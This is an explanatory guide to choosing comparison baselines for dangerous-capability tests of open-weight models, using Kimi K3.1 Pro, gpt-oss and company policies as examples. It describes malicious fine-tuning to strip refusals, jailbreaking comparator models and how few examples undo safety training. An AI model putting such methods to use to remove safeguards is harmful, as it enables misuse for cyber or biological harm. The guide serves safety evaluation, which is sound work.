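# Choosing comparison baselines for fine-tuned open-weight model results

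## What a comparison baseline is and how it changes a finding

A comparison baseline is the alternative against which a tester judges an AI model's score on a test of dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into computers or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers need a baseline most when they plan to publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Before publishing, a developer may retrain the model as an attacker would and test it for these capabilities. The score shows what the retrained model can do, but whether publishing the weights would increase the danger also depends on what attackers can already do, which the baseline represents.

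### Open weights and why testers imitate attackers

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) are available on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. People often call such models open source, although most of their developers do not release the training data or the training pipeline, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. People can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls.

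A closed developer who finds criminals using its model can block their accounts or withdraw the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that once weights are published, the developer and hosting sites can stop further downloads but cannot revoke existing copies, which users can share through peer-to-peer networks. The developer also cannot see how people use copies on private machines. A developer can still open a closed model later, but releasing weights is irreversible, so the evidence about danger has to come before release. For example, vetted security partners first examined the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, and its weights came out only after the safety evaluations.

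Testing the model exactly as the developer plans to publish it would not show what an attacker could do with it, though. Most models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker who has the weights can remove that behavior with more training. Tse and colleagues describe how a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and how the attacker can prompt the model to write those examples. Methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have also held up poorly. Researchers have broken some of the best by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on as few as ten unrelated examples.

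In malicious fine-tuning, testers take the attacker's role and train the model further to remove its refusals and increase its dangerous abilities. They then test the result. OpenAI used the term in 2025 in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, a study of its own open-weight model gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues accept that the danger of someone retraining a model with trillions of parameters comes mainly from well-resourced groups, but a single such group could strip the safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. They therefore want developers to assess the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, rather than the model as released.

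A dangerous-capability test is a set of tasks that resemble steps of a real attack, with a rule for what counts as success. NIST, the US standards agency, published results for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, from tests by British and American government institutes. In one test, the model attacked a simulated corporate network along a 32-step path. In another, ExploitBench, it had to develop exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to attack a program. No real company is attacked, so the results measure ability under set conditions and do not forecast crime. They also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into training, tools, prompts and repeated attempts to bring out the most a model can do.

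On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average. That number is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the average of 28.5 steps for the most capable American models. On the institutes' preliminary cyber tests, K3 did better than GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open-weight model. A reader's impression of K3 therefore depends a good deal on which comparison comes first.

### Marginal uplift and absolute risk

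The quantity that a baseline helps to estimate is marginal uplift: what an attacker can do with the new model beyond what the same attacker could do without it. As a subtraction:

marginal uplift = (the attacker's success with the new model and everything else available) − (the same attacker's success with everything else available)

The phrase "the same attacker" matters because if testers compare a novice who has the model with an expert who lacks it, the difference mixes the effect of the model with the effect of expertise. "Everything else available" matters because people who download a new model keep their search engine and older models, and can ignore the new model if it is worse. The uplift from one more tool, properly measured, should therefore not fall below zero unless the attacker wastes time on a bad tool.

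Absolute risk is the danger that exists when the model is available, without subtracting the danger that would exist anyway. Developers often manage it with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their own policy requires safeguards or forbids release.

Absolute ability and uplift can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose two hypothetical models are tested on 100 tasks. An attacker using model A completes 60 tasks, and would have completed 55 without it. An attacker using model B completes 20, and would have completed 2 without it. Absolute ability is higher with model A, at 60 tasks against 20, but model B provides more uplift, at 18 tasks against 5. A developer with a threshold of 50 tasks would hold back model A and publish model B, while a developer who looked only at uplift would worry more about model B.

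The second term in the subtraction is what a future attacker would have managed without the release. Nobody can observe that, so testers need a baseline to stand in for it. Four baselines are in common use. For each, the tester must pick a comparator, which is the particular model, tool or group of people that gets scored.

| Baseline | What it stands for | If the fine-tuned model scores clearly higher | If it does not |
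|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models already released | What attackers can already download and modify | Release adds an ability that nobody can withdraw | Release adds little on this test |
| Closed frontier models | The best AI that exists behind a developer's controls | Release moves the limit of what any AI can do | The ability exists, but release removes the controls around it |
| Internet search | What a person can find without AI | The model gives more than public information | The model mostly repeats what is public |
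| Human experts | The skill an attacker would otherwise need to have or hire | The model might replace scarce skill | Skill remains an obstacle |

These four comparisons measure different things. A model can easily beat internet search and still add nothing beyond the open models people already have.

### Where the marginal approach came from

The idea of a comparison baseline entered the debate over open models when the two sides were mostly not addressing each other's arguments. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from biology. Some researchers had shown that an open language model could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that the same information was on the internet. Both groups were right about the facts, but they disagreed because only the second discounted information that people could already get without the model.

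A policy brief had already suggested a remedy. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a convening on openness in AI, the brief invited people to judge open models by their marginal risk relative to closed models or to technologies that existed before. Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 authors from universities, companies and nonprofits, turned this into a procedure in February 2024. It has six steps, and scam emails aimed at a particular person (spear-phishing) make a convenient illustration:

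1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. A lone scammer and a state agency will go about it differently.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People were sending such emails long before.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk. A filter may catch a scam email equally well whether a person or a model wrote it, in which case the model adds less than its fluent prose suggests.
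5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new part of the risk, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast the models will improve or become cheaper to run.

A score on a capability test belongs to step four, and a baseline connects that step to step two. Most such tests leave out the defences in steps three and five, so a model that doubles the number of exploits an attacker can write does not necessarily double the number of successful break-ins.

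The paper allowed comparison with the world as it is or with hypothetical alternatives, such as offering the same model only through an interface. It required analysts who chose the interface comparison to examine how well the interface's safeguards work, rather than assume that a closed release is safe.

They then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different danger, and found the analysis incomplete in six. By their scoring, four of the seven (on spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biosecurity) offered no evidence of marginal risk. They noted that an incomplete analysis may be sound in what it covers but cannot, by itself, establish that open models have made society less safe. Such an analysis also cannot rule out that they have.

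In this literature, "marginal" means "additional", as it does in economics, rather than "tiny", as it does in everyday English, and the addition can be large. Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite conclusions in two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for tools that automatically search software for vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had such tools and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models for this purpose. They found "considerable marginal risk" for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop and face-swapping programs had existed for years, and a single Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 such images, but open image models made the problem worse because users could fine-tune them to depict a specific person and non-experts could then easily use the result.

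The first of those verdicts is now dated, because it rested on a lack of evidence in early 2024, when models were far weaker at hacking than they are now. The paper itself expected marginal risk to change as capabilities improved. The procedure has held up better, but, as the paper acknowledges, it cannot weigh risk against the benefits of openness or deal with dangers that nobody has thought of. Critics also worry about what happens when each release raises the baseline for the next one.

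More than two years later, Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

### One score and several findings

Moonshot AI's published material on K3.1 Pro is unusually useful for seeing what a baseline does. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to carry out tasks. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws grew with the amount of post-training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company removed both for the open release but kept the ordinary coding tasks. It also trained a version with both left in, for comparison.

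Moonshot's own test consists of recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and it succeeds if it can make the program run code of its choosing. It has three attempts at each task. K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's figures for three other models on the same test, and the 81% looks different next to each one.

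| Comparator | Comparator's score | K3.1 Pro minus comparator | How the 81% reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data cuts | 90.5% | −9.5 points | A reduction |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | +47.7 points | A large rise |
| V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek | 85.7% | −4.7 points | Nothing new |

All three readings are arithmetically correct. They do not bear equally on the decision to publish.

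Moonshot chose to compare the released model with an unfiltered version. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said it had shown that filtering the data lowered the model's offensive performance. Filtering did lower it, and by one measure the effect is substantial, because the released model fails on 19% of the tasks, twice the unfiltered version's 9.5%. The effect looks smaller against the whole rise since K3. The unfiltered version scored 57.2 points above K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. More importantly, attackers never had the unfiltered version, so withholding it does not make the released model less useful to them.

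K3 is a better stand-in for what attackers had, since its weights were already public. The new release is a very large improvement for someone whose best tool was K3. But attackers had no reason to use K3 if any company offered a stronger model as a free download.

Of the three comparators, V4.1-Flash is the most relevant to judging the effect of K3.1 Pro's release, because it was already available as an open model from another developer and, by Moonshot's count, scored higher on the same tasks. If that comparison is fair, K3.1 Pro did not raise the best score an attacker could get on this test from open weights.

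Even so, −4.7 points is not the marginal uplift, because an attacker can use both models and the two may fail on different tasks. V4.1-Flash left 14.3% of the tasks unsolved. Given only the overall percentages, the uplift on this test could be anywhere from zero, if K3.1 Pro solves none of those tasks, to 14.3 points, if it solves all of them. Finding the actual figure would require the results for each task.

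Moonshot's stated aim implies another baseline, the closed models that are already public. The company did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and, in Maier's account, it said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) has since made a similar comparison on different tests. On three new simulated networks, the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026. By this comparison, the release did not create a new level of ability, but it did make an existing level available outside a company's controls, which neither model's score measures.

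The result can also be read without a comparator. Maier remarks that 81% on real exploit tasks is high in absolute terms for a model that anyone will be able to download. Nothing about V4.1-Flash refutes this point about absolute risk, because the existence of one dangerous model doesn't make another safe.

Another caution for all of these numbers is that the 81% describes the model as Moonshot trained it, and an attacker with the weights could try to teach it the missing material. Tse and colleagues report that models resist this far better when developers filter the training data from the start than when they patch a finished model. Moonshot's case falls between the two because it filtered the data for later training on top of an existing K3, and it isn't clear how much of that resistance carries over. It would be more informative to compare a maliciously fine-tuned K3.1 Pro with a V4.1-Flash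 fine-tuned the same way.

### Comparing a model with itself

The unfiltered K3.1 Pro is used in a type of comparison that is easy to confuse with the four baselines. In this type, the tester compares two versions of the same model, either before and after malicious fine-tuning or with and without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues call the difference in dangerous ability between the versions with and without safeguards the "safety gap", and they cite evidence that it widens as models get larger. They want developers to estimate the gap before training begins, since it bears on how large a model to build and how much to spend on safety training.

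The safety gap measures how much tampering adds to a model's capability, and it can be large even when releasing the model adds nothing to what attackers can already do. Suppose a new model solves 5% of a test's tasks with its refusals in place and 60% after an attacker removes them, and a fine-tuned open model that is already public solves exactly the same 60%. The safety gap is 55 points, but the marginal uplift over the public model is zero. Reporting the 55-point gap would be accurate and would show that the safeguards are weak, but the release would leave an attacker no better off.

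The opposite case, a model that rarely refuses to begin with, is more dangerous to misread, and Kimi K3 comes close to it. NIST reported that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations during the institutes' tests. An attacker would have had few refusals to remove, so the gap due to refusals on those tasks must have been small. Someone who saw only that gap might find it reassuring, even though it was small because the model already attempted the tasks before any fine-tuning.

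Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself helps testers interpret a malicious fine-tuning result, because such training removes refusals and may also teach the model new skills. If a score rises from 5% to 60%, those two numbers don't show how much of the rise comes from willingness and how much from skill. Testers can separate the two with a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained or configured not to refuse. If the helpful-only version already scores 55%, then about 50 of the 55 points came from removing refusals and only about 5 from the attacker's additional training. The uplift from release is still unknown, because none of the three scores involves another model, a search engine or a human expert.

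## Deciding which question the comparison must answer

Which comparison to run depends on the decision it will inform. The first step is to write down that decision, the attacker, and what the attacker would use if the weights stayed private. These mostly determine the baseline.

It helps to choose the question before anyone sees the scores. K3.1 Pro's 81% could be read as a reduction, a large rise or nothing new, depending on the baseline, and a tester who already knows the numbers can drift toward whichever comparison suits them. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should commit in advance to a description of the attacker, much as medical researchers and economists file an analysis plan before a trial. Those fields adopted this practice because results reported without it were systematically distorted.

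### From the decision to the baseline

The question "Is this model dangerous?" is too broad to determine which baseline to use. Developers more often choose between publishing the weights and offering the model only through an interface, or between publishing now and waiting. Sometimes they are only deciding whether to keep testing. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's policy since April 2026, a model that does as well as human experts on professional-level hacking challenges is then tested on harder, more realistic ones. Experts are a sensible baseline for that decision, although the comparison doesn't show what attackers could already do.

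The third item, the alternative, is what this attacker would actually use instead, which may not be the best tool that exists. A closed model counts as an alternative only to the extent that the attacker can get past its safeguards. An open model with a trillion parameters counts only if the attacker can run it or knows a website that does.

If the question is whether a release adds to what people can already download, the baseline should be the best existing open-weight models. This question is the closest to the decision to publish, because the developer controls only whether one more model becomes available. The existing models need the same malicious fine-tuning as the new one, because an attacker could fine-tune them too.

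If the question is whether a model helps a novice at all, the appropriate baseline is internet search. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a study that compared access to a model with "existing resources (i.e., the internet)". A positive result shows that the model is useful to someone with bad intentions, though an older model might have helped just as much.

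Defenders instead want to know how long they have to prepare, so the useful baseline for them is the closed frontier. If closed models reached an ability eight months before any open model did, software companies have had up to eight months to use those models to find and fix their own flaws. If the open model gets there first, they have had none. Moonshot's condition that K3.1 Pro stay behind closed models that had been public for at least three months makes much more sense as an answer to this question than to the first one.

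The last common question is whether the model is as good as a specialist, and answering it requires a baseline of human experts. The question matters when an attacker is held back because they have no specialist and can't hire one.

### Describing the attacker

Developers are often vague about the attacker. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve AI companies, as they stood in April 2026. The coding company Magic gave the most specific one, a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and several, including Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, described no attacker. Although open-weight models can't be withdrawn once released, major developers of them, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published nothing on the subject.

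The vagueness makes companies' results hard to compare. Two laboratories can both report "little uplift" while each is, in Zhang's phrase, "measuring a delta against a different zero", because one meant uplift for a biology student and the other meant uplift for a state program.

Zhang's remedy is a taxonomy of six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table shows the range of each attribute and its values for two invented attackers. The last row is not in the taxonomy but is necessary for a comparison.

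| Attribute | Range of tiers | Novice without hardware | Funded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (with AI) | From typing prompts into existing services to inventing new methods | Basic: types prompts | Expert: can retrain the weights |
| Prior domain knowledge | From none to intuitive mastery | Aware: knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Skilled: works and troubleshoots alone |
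| Organizational capacity | From one person to an institution of 100 or more | One person | 12 to 30 people with defined roles |
| Operational infrastructure | From public resources to large permanent facilities | Public resources | Its own purpose-built equipment |
| Financial capacity | From under $1,000 to over $10 million | Under $1,000 | $1 million to $10 million |
| Time horizon | From under a day to over six months | One week to a month | Over six months |
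| What they would use otherwise | (not in the taxonomy) | Search, and hosted models that mostly refuse | The best open model, which they fine-tune themselves |

Keeping the attributes apart is useful because real attackers are strong in some and weak in others. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalized graduate student in microbiology who has a university laboratory but little money. A model helps this student little by explaining biology but might help more with planning, so Zhang would test planning, with trained biologists as participants. A second example, five criminals with good tools but little knowledge of their targets, calls for nearly the opposite test.

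The tiers are less precise than they look, though. Zhang's student has hardly used AI beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, yet the profile places the student in the second tier, for people who run their own models. If the taxonomy's author can be off by a tier, two companies filling it in separately will probably disagree too. The taxonomy is still better than "low-skilled", because a reader can see the disagreement.

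Zhang's taxonomy also shows which attackers malicious fine-tuning simulates. Retraining weights is an Expert skill, and large-scale retraining, such as OpenAI's work with gpt-oss, falls in the $1 million to $10 million band. A score from such a test therefore reflects what a funded team could do. It applies to novices only if someone else retrains the model and makes the result available to them.

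### One release, two attackers

Suppose both attackers get the same 100 tasks, and consider two hypothetical releases. Model A is small, rarely refuses, and is cheap to use through hosting companies, but after fine-tuning it is about as capable as the best open model already available. Model B is very large and more capable than any existing open model. Its hosted version reliably refuses dangerous requests, and only someone with substantial computing hardware can retrain it.

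| Release | Attacker | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Novice | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Model A | Funded team | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Model B | Novice | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| Model B | Funded team | 60 | 80 | 20 |

Model A helps the novice a lot because the novice no longer has to retrain anything. The team gains almost nothing from it because they could always retrain a model themselves. Model B helps the team a lot but gives the novice almost nothing. A developer who tested only the team would therefore publish A and worry about B, while one who tested only novices would do the opposite.

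The novice's 1 point from model B depends on nobody hosting a copy with the refusals removed, and the developer should write that assumption down. Tse and colleagues warned that a single capable group could make and share such a copy. If that happened, the novice's score might rise to 50 weeks after release, when the developer could no longer do anything about it.

Comparing one attacker's score with the model to the other's score without it doesn't measure the uplift for either attacker. The difference between the team's 80 with model B and the novice's 15 without it is 65 points, more than three times the uplift that either attacker gets from that model.

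### OpenAI's High threshold

Company policies answer these questions, usually in a definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model rated High.

Two parentheses in the definition largely determine the comparison. The first describes a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so the attacker is closer to a science student than to a random member of the public. The second sets the alternative as "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT. In practice that is roughly internet search, and the date is fixed. A new model that only matches one people can already download may therefore still be High, because the downloadable model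 isn't part of the baseline.

The definition does not cover a model that helps only experts, and only with known threats. OpenAI's next level, Critical, covers models that help experts with novel threats or that can run the whole process themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI had rated o1-preview "medium" for helping experts plan known biological threats. OpenAI then dropped its low and medium levels, saying they had played no part in how it ran the framework. Microsoft's policy still has a Medium level for this case.

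OpenAI's framework also uses different baselines for different dangers. In cybersecurity, a model has High capability if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, but the framework specifies neither a date nor a particular attacker for the comparison. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is what OpenAI's own researchers could do in 2024.

A separate clause covers other companies' current models. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it says so publicly, and that its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. So the 2021 baseline determines whether a model is High, but current models can affect how OpenAI responds to that classification. The last condition is hard to meet for an open release.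 If the other developer's model is also open, OpenAI would need protections that survive in the weights themselves, such as filtered training data.

OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when it rated a model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. The definitions may soon change, because two weeks earlier OpenAI had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" them along with the rest of the framework.

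### Meta's change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Meta at first used a much stricter standard for what counts against a model. In its first framework, Meta (2025) reserved the top level, Critical, for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The outcome also had to be "net new", or impossible at present "with existing tools and resources". The baseline therefore included all other available tools and resources, and it grew as new ones were released.

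If this test is taken literally, almost no model meets it, because there is usually another route to the same harm, such as a rival model, a hired criminal or a patient expert. Two equally dangerous models can both fail it, since the scenario would still occur if only one of them were unavailable. The test is also all or nothing. A model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 40% fails because the attacker could have succeeded without it.

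Meta's reasoning at one point shows how the word "uniquely" can mislead. Meta concludes in its framework that if a model does not uniquely enable an essential step, "this essential part is still a barrier". That is true if the model can't do the step, but not if both the model and a rival can.

Meta used the test to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model merely because the model has some worrying skill. Without such a guard, a policy can lead a developer to withhold a model that only repeats a textbook, which would hurt legitimate users without hindering attackers. A model could also fail the test more easily than it might seem, because "net new" was defined by whether the outcome was already possible at that scale, for that actor and at that cost. Hiring an expert, for example, is not an alternative for someone with $1,000. How often a model could fail therefore depended on how narrowly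 Meta wrote the scenario.

The "uniquely enable" test determined whether Meta would stop development, but it was not the only obstacle to publication. Meta would also not release a model rated High, meaning one that gave "significant uplift" toward a scenario without enabling it. A model that enabled a whole scenario, when another model could too, fit neither definition, because it was not unique enough for Critical and, strictly read, too capable for High. If Meta measured its uplift against that other model, it would find none and could rate the model Moderate and release it.

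The decision to publish depends on how much the model adds for a given attacker, so a developer should subtract what attackers can already do. The guard includes this subtraction, but it then applies the wrong test, which is whether anything remains that only this model can do.

In April 2026 Meta made "substantially contribute" the main standard. A model meets it by being "a material factor" in the outcome, so partial help now counts, as does help that another model could also give. Meta still uses "uniquely enable" in one of the two routes to Critical, for a deployment whose risk it cannot mitigate. An outcome is now net new if it is impossible with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so it can be net new even if earlier AI models already made it possible.

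The cyber scenarios changed in the same direction. In 2025 the victim had to have state-of-the-art defenses, and the attack had to either cost significantly less than services on the black market or take little time. Now the victim need only have typical defenses, and the attack is compared with what is feasible "within the ecosystem absent Frontier AI capabilities".

The new wording covers more models, but the consequences are less strict. High used to mean "Do not release" and now means "Deploy with mitigations", while Critical used to mean stopping development and now means continuing with mitigations. The change may be smaller for open-weight models, because the mitigations have to bring the risk down to Moderate. Meta assumes that attackers can retrain these models, so refusals alone are unlikely to be enough.

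Meta still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models", an older phrase that fits poorly with the rest of the policy. A model might help novices far more than search does but only as much as an open model they already use. That model would be High under OpenAI's definition and could have been Moderate under Meta's 2025 wording. Under Meta's 2026 wording it seems to be a material factor, yet a study whose control group had existing models would find no uplift. A tester applying the policy would do well to run two control groups, one with existing models and one without any AI, and report both.

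### Matching question, attacker and baseline

| Question | Attacker to imagine | Baseline | Error if the tester uses another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this release add to what people can already download? | A team able to fine-tune | The best open-weight models, fine-tuned the same way | With search, the release gets credit for help that older models already give |
| Does it help a novice at all? | Someone with basic training and no hardware | Internet search, without AI | With open models, two equally harmful models show no difference and both look harmless |
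| How long do defenders have? | Anyone whom closed models' safeguards have kept out so far | Closed frontier models | With open models, an ability that defenders have known for months looks brand new |
| Is it as good as a specialist? | A group that lacks an expert and can't hire one | Human experts | With a weaker model, a large lead passes for expertise |
| Does it cross a company's threshold? | The one in the policy | The one in the policy, such as tools from 2021 | With today's models, a model that should count as High passes |

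## Comparing with the best open-weight models already released

Testers can measure what a new release adds to the models people can already download by comparing the release with the strongest of those models. The comparison is only as good as their search for that model and their effort to get the best performance from it.

### Choosing the comparators

A comparator has to be a model people can download on the date of the test. Testers should check the list of comparators again just before release, because new models can come out during an evaluation. When OpenAI evaluated gpt-oss in 2025, it started with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main comparator, then added Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking when they came out partway through. The list should exclude models that have been announced but not released, and include models that their developers have taken down, since copies remain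 in circulation.

The comparator should also be the strongest model available in the dangerous domain, which may not be the strongest overall. A model that leads at coding may know little virology, especially if its developer filtered biology out of the training data. The choice of test also matters, because the model that scores highest on WMDP, a widely used question set, could easily be the wrong comparator. Epoch AI, a research organisation, considers the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about real biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, another widely used question set. One reason is that the Virology Capabilities Test targets tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down.

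Often there is no single strongest model. OpenAI found that none of the open models it tested in biology consistently beat the others. Average scores are then misleading. Suppose one existing model scores 60% on a first test and 40% on a second, another scores 40% and 60%, and a new model scores 56% on both. The new model's average is 6 points higher than either existing model's. But an attacker who picks the right existing model for each job can already get 60% on both tests, so the new model is 4 points behind on each. Testers should compare the new model with the best existing score on each test.

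The list also depends on the attacker's budget. A developer worried about both a funded team and a student with one graphics card needs a separate list for each, containing the strongest models that the attacker can afford to run and, if skilled enough, to retrain.

Finally, testers need to run the comparators under the same conditions as the new model. Most tests score a refusal as a wrong answer, so a comparator that knows 60% of the answers but refuses half of those questions gets 30%. Testers can get around refusals with jailbreak prompts or train the refusals away. They can do that training themselves on an open model, but they depend on the developer for a helpful-only version of a closed one. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio worked with both OpenAI's launch candidate and a "railfree", or helpful-only, version that OpenAI supplied.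 Tools, number of attempts and reasoning effort also need to match. If only one model has a web browser, part of the difference in their scores comes from the browser.

### How OpenAI trained and tested gpt-oss

The best-documented comparison of this kind is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published with the model on August 5, 2025. Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also examines whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to reach the company's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

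OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist training data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished model. The testers used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, so in that respect their attacker was better equipped than most real attackers with the same budget.

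They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly 0%. The model could still answer graduate-level science questions about as well as before.

For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had substantially raised biology scores in the company's earlier work. The training data included public biology and chemistry questions, internal sets on tacit knowledge and organic chemistry, and the browsing tasks behind OpenAI's Deep Research product. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

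The cybersecurity training consisted of 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player exploits a flaw or breaks a code to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal with standard hacking tools and a browser that could not open sites with the solutions. The testers reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test.

The cyber training achieved little. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the measurement noise, and no version of the model got through any of five simulated networks unaided. OpenAI gives several reasons. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much because the trained model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and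 giving up too early, that the model had already been trained on extensively.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model, so the study doesn't show whether gpt-oss added to what open models could already do in hacking. A comparison with open models would have been useless on the simulated networks, where every score was zero. It might have been informative on the professional challenges, because the fine-tuned model came within three points of o3 and could have been well ahead of every open model.

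### Results against open models in biology

The biology comparison included DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI used jailbreaks to get around the models' refusals but did not fine-tune them or give them a browser. To estimate what a browser might add, the testers also scored Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that searches the web and writes reports. It is an imperfect stand-in for R1 with browsing, because OpenAI had inferred from public statements that it was built on R1 and could not tell whether Perplexity had retrained the model or only connected it to a search tool.

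OpenAI ran four biology tests itself and another four with SecureBio.

| Test | What the model has to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Within noise of all three |
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how | About level with Kimi K2 |
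| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory protocol | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in a protocol that is not online | Clearly better than the open models |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Answer questions on pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare expert knowledge | About 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing |

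On the first three tests, an existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. On TroubleshootingBench, the fine-tuned model had a statistically significant lead, as did the original gpt-oss, so the malicious fine-tuning doesn't explain the lead. OpenAI also compared the other open models with the released gpt-oss without browsing, which is closer to how it tested those models. On most tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

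SecureBio's result, the only outside measurement, looks less favourable to the release because it showed the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a small lead over R1-0528, the one open model in the comparison. R1-0528 was the most capable open model when SecureBio did its work, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after the analysis was complete. OpenAI then ran its own comparisons, partly because of uncertainty about the software that had given R1 its browser, and found both newer models competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The evidence against the lead therefore comes from OpenAI's internal tests.

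Comparing with the two newer models was legitimate, since anyone could download them by the time gpt-oss came out. But the answer to OpenAI's second question depended on timing. If the company had finished before those models appeared, it would have had to explain a lead over R1.

OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier. In the abstract of the version presented at the ICLR conference, OpenAI wrote that the results led its researchers to believe the "net new harm" was limited. This is a larger claim, because the tests compared answers to questions, and a conclusion about harm also needs assumptions about who would use the model and whether they could do the laboratory work.

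### Only one of the models was fine-tuned

The main weakness of the comparison is that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but none of its open competitors. OpenAI acknowledges this, writing of the competitors that "we are underestimating their true worst-case capabilities". Without gpt-oss, an attacker with a seven-figure budget could have fine-tuned R1 instead.

What the testers reported for each test was:

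reported gap = (fine-tuned new model's score) − (comparator's score without fine-tuning)

What they needed was:

true gap = (fine-tuned new model's score) − (comparator's score after the same fine-tuning)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the improvement that the comparator would have made, so:

reported gap = true gap + comparator's unmeasured gain

The gain should not be negative, because an attacker whose training makes a model worse can go back to the original. So apart from random error, the reported gap is never smaller than the true gap. The table gives an example using a hypothetical new model that scores 50 after fine-tuning.

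| Comparator's score as tested | Reported gap | Comparator's unmeasured gain | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| 46 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
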